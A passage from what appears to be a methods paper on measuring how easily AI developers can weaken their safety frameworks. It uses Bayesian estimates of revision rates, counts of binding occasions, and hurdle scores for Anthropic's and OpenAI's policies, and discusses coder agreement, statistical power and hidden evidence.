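with $W$ reported next to it. For A and B this makes no difference, since they still score 0.1 and 0.4.

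### Estimating a weakening rate

To use the record as a test, researchers need to estimate how often a developer weakens its framework. A raw rate is a poor estimate when there is little data. For example, a framework published yesterday would have a weakening rate of zero and look perfectly stable.

A Bayesian estimate begins with a prior, a statement of which rates are plausible before one sees the record, and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose weakening revisions happen at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year. The number in $T$ years then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. A convenient prior is the Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of one weakening revision a year and treats lower rates as more likely than higher ones. After $n$ weakening revisions in $T$ years, the updated distribution is Gamma($1+n$, $1+T$), and its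 mean is

$$\frac{1+n}{1+T}.$$

With three weakening revisions in 2.8 years, this is $4/3.8$, or 1.05 a year. The chance of a year without a weakening revision is

$$W = \left(\frac{1+T}{2+T}\right)^{1+n} = \left(\frac{3.8}{4.8}\right)^4 \approx 0.39.$$

This chance runs from 0 to 1, so it can serve as the record score. A new framework gets 0.5, a reasonable score when nothing is known.

The estimate is still very uncertain. The rate has a 95 percent probability of being between 0.29 and 2.3 a year, so the developer could plausibly weaken its framework anywhere from once every three or four years to more than twice a year. The prior also has a large effect. A Gamma(1, 4) prior has a mean of 0.25, the same as the average amendment rate of the democracies in Tsebelis's book. With this prior, the same record gives a rate of 0.59 and raises $W$ to 0.58.

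Anthropic's changelog covers 2.8 years up to the latest revision, but the number of weakening revisions depends on how one counts revisions that both weakened and strengthened the policy.

| What counts as a weakening revision | Number | Estimated rate per year | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only weakened the policy | 1 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Weakening changes outnumbered strengthening ones | 3 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
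| It included at least one clearly weakening change | 5 | 1.58 | 0.25 |

The middle rule leaves out version 3.0, the revision that ended Anthropic's commitment to keep risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for Anthropic, because its revisions became much more frequent in 2026.

### Counting occasions instead of years

Binding occasions, when following a rule would require its author to give something up, are a better denominator than years because they better measure how severely events have tested a framework. A rule about models that can build weapons does not restrain a developer whose models are nowhere near that ability, so keeping the rule for ten years would prove very little.

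Suppose developer X has gone five years without a binding occasion or a weakening revision. Developer Y has had eight binding occasions in two years and weakened its framework on one of them. If $k$ is the number of occasions on which a developer weakened the rule and $m$ is the total, a simple estimate of the chance that it will do so next time is

$$\frac{k+1}{m+2}.$$

This formula begins at one half, for a developer with no history, and moves towards the observed share as occasions accumulate.

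| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weakening revisions per year | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Estimated chance of weakening at the next occasion | 50% | 20% |

X looks four times as stable as Y when stability is measured in years. Counting by occasions shows that Y has kept its rule seven times out of eight, but it doesn't show how X would behave.

Researchers have to decide what counts as an occasion, ideally before they look at what the developer did. They should include near misses, because a developer can avoid an occasion by resolving doubt in its own favour. Two examples are Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research and its same decision about its July 2026 models. Anthropic conceded that the first decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and METR questioned the second.

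Crossing a threshold isn't always a binding occasion. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the threshold may have barely burdened the company, since the policy then required little that was new. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is a clearer case, because the company delayed its largest training run while it applied its existing rules. If a rule is kept on one binding occasion, the estimated chance that it will be weakened on the next falls from 50 to 33 percent. That is still very little evidence, though it is more than several uneventful years would provide.

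### Two real frameworks

The table applies the hurdle questions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The ranges run from the strictest defensible answer to the most generous.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Another body must consent | 1 | 0–1 |
| Management does not control that body | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| An outsider must consent | 0 | 0 |
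| Notice before a change takes effect | 0 | 0 |
| Differences and reasons published | 0.5 | 0.5–1 |
| **Formal hurdle** | **0.3–0.5** | **0.1–0.6** |
| Clear thresholds | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Outside check, limited by access to evidence | 0–0.5 | 0 |
| **Interpretive hurdle** | **0–0.5** | **0–0.25** |
| **Minimum** | **0–0.5** | **0–0.25** |

The only doubt about Anthropic's formal hurdle is how independent its board is. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees may be able to overrule the Trust.

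OpenAI's range is much wider, mainly because it is unclear whether the "oversight" that OpenAI assigns to two board-level bodies includes the power to refuse updates. The range would narrow to 0.3–0.6 if OpenAI added a sentence requiring their consent, and to 0.1–0.2 if it added one saying they could not block an update. Reporting a single figure of 0.35 would hide this uncertainty and wrongly imply that the framework is known to be moderately rigid.

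No choice of weights for the five formal questions would separate the two companies' score ranges. Under any weights, the most generous answers for OpenAI give it a score at least as high as the strictest answers give Anthropic, and the reverse is also true. Debating the weights would therefore not help distinguish the companies, but asking OpenAI what it means by "oversight" would.

On the interpretive hurdle, OpenAI specifies in advance which test results suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework sets out no levels for harmful manipulation and describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but does not have to, so it scores 0 for an outside check.

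Anthropic gets up to 0.5 for an outside check because its policy requires external review in some cases and the trust can request it in others. The reviewers see almost everything, but their power is limited. Anthropic sends them a risk report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes to complete the reviews earlier in future and may eventually require this. It also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not whether the company's decisions were right.

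Both ranges start at zero and they overlap, so the score does not show which framework is more rigid. Neither appears rigid enough to stop a determined management, since Anthropic scores only 0.5 even on the most generous reading.

In 2023, a score like this could have shown readers that Anthropic's strongest promises were only as secure as its procedure for amending them.

### Agreement between raters

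If two coders score the same framework differently, the scores depend partly on who did the coding. Each coder should work alone, and the researchers should publish the original answers before anyone discusses them. Stelling and colleagues revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how much the coders had disagreed.

Eight hurdle questions about twelve frameworks give 96 answers. Suppose two coders agree on 80 percent of them and chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then 0.67, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.80. The real uncertainty is greater, because answers about the same document are not independent. Even having two people code every framework METR counted in December 2025 would not be enough to distinguish moderate agreement from very good agreement.

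The questions about revisions need a separate test. Constitutional experts easily agreed on whether an amendment had happened, with Tsebelis reporting 15 disputes among 866 amendments. Grading the importance of amendments was harder, and when the median fell between two grades, Tsebelis chose the lower one. The median is a sensible single answer, but researchers should also publish the spread, because a median of 2 could come from three experts who all answered 2 or from three who answered 1, 2 and 3.

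Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy would make a good test case. On its web page, Anthropic describes the revision as two minor updates that do not significantly change the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledges some substantive changes. Researchers could give half the coders the company's description and the other half the old and new texts. If the two groups coded the revision differently, the score would depend on how a developer describes its own changes.

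### Prediction of later revisions

A more demanding test is whether the hurdle scores predict what developers do next. Researchers would publish their scores on a fixed date, wait a year or two, then have different coders classify the new revisions without knowing the scores. Frameworks with high hurdles should rarely weaken, especially on binding occasions, while those with low hurdles might weaken often or not at all.

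The small number of AI frameworks is a serious obstacle to testing a score. Tsebelis found a correlation of about −0.34 between constitutional rigidity and the frequency of amendment across 94 democracies. If the relationship were equally strong for AI frameworks, a study of twelve would have about an 18 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. An 80 percent chance would require about 68 frameworks.

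Researchers could get more data by scoring individual rules. Twelve frameworks with ten rules each would provide 120 observations, but rules in the same document tend to be kept or changed together. If the correlation between rules in the same document were 0.3, the 120 rules would provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. The extra data would mainly help measure the interpretive hurdle, since rules in one document usually share an amendment procedure. Scoring old versions of frameworks would also help, provided that the coders did not know what happened later.

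If no framework scores above 0.5, researchers cannot learn whether high hurdles restrain developers, even with more data of this kind. They could add other promises by AI companies that are harder to change, such as OpenAI's agreement with state attorneys general about its corporate structure, but the comparison would be rough because these promises cover different subjects.

### Sensitivity to weights

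Anyone who uses an average should check how often the ranking survives a change of weights. With weights $w_H$, $w_I$ and $w_W$ that add up to 1, framework A has a higher average than B whenever

$$w_I - w_H < 0.25.$$

A therefore scores higher unless the interpretive hurdle is weighted much more heavily than the formal one. If a researcher drew the weights at random, with every combination equally likely, A would score higher about 72 percent of the time. That figure is worth publishing with the ranking, but it is not the probability that A is more rigid. If rigidity depends on the easiest escape route, B is more rigid however many sets of weights favour A.

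To test the minimum, researchers should instead vary the reference points on the two scales and drop each coding question in turn to see whether the ranking changes.

### Vague and empty commitments

A developer can look stable by promising very little. If its whole framework were a clear promise to publish a safety report each year, it would have no reason to weaken that promise. After three years without a revision, its record score would be 0.8, about twice the 0.39 that Anthropic gets under the middle counting rule.

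Vague promises cause a similar problem. They seldom need amending, so the record gives vague frameworks high marks for stability. The interpretive hurdle partly accounts for this vagueness by giving low marks for unclear thresholds.

One remedy is to score a rule only if the coder can describe a realistic situation in which the developer would want to break it. The first version of Anthropic's policy passes easily because, as GovAI recounts, it committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap would not pass, since the company explicitly declines to treat them as hard commitments. Researchers should publish the number of passing rules alongside the rigidity score, so that readers don't mistake a rigid framework with few passing rules for a demanding one.

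This remedy is imperfect because a developer could add strict rules for situations it never expects to face. Coders can estimate how soon each rule is likely to matter, but they will be guessing about where the technology is going.

Developers could also move their real requirements into a document that is easier to change. The solution is to score the document that contains the requirement. The safeguards in Anthropic's risk reports would score only about 0.1 on the five formal questions, even though the policy that requires the reports scores at least 0.3.

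### Hidden evidence

Coders may never notice a revision if a company replaces a file on its website without comment. Researchers can easily catch such changes by saving dated copies of every framework and comparing them automatically. Some companies help with this. Anthropic, for example, keeps a dated archive of former roadmap goals. Its August risk report also has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which lists new thresholds, coverage dates and redaction rules. Coders can check that section against the changelog.

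Evidence about a developer's decisions is harder to get. When a company withholds it, coders should record the full range of possible answers rather than 0.5, because a midpoint makes missing evidence look like a moderate score. Outside reviewers can narrow the range if they are free to disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions, as METR was in November.

Breaches of the rules may also stay inside the company. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and updates its board on the reports every quarter. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. But it does not have to tell the public about a confirmed breach, even one that involves a serious safety risk. Anthropic could give coders data without exposing anyone who made a report by publishing how many reports it received and how many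 it confirmed.

Decisions that a company never discloses have no such remedy, but researchers can calculate how much they might matter. Suppose a developer weakened a rule on $k$ of $m$ known occasions, and there may have been $u$ others that nobody outside knows about. The true share is between

$$\frac{k}{m+u} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+u}{m+u}.$$

With one weakening in five known occasions and three hidden ones, the share could be anywhere from 13 to 50 percent.
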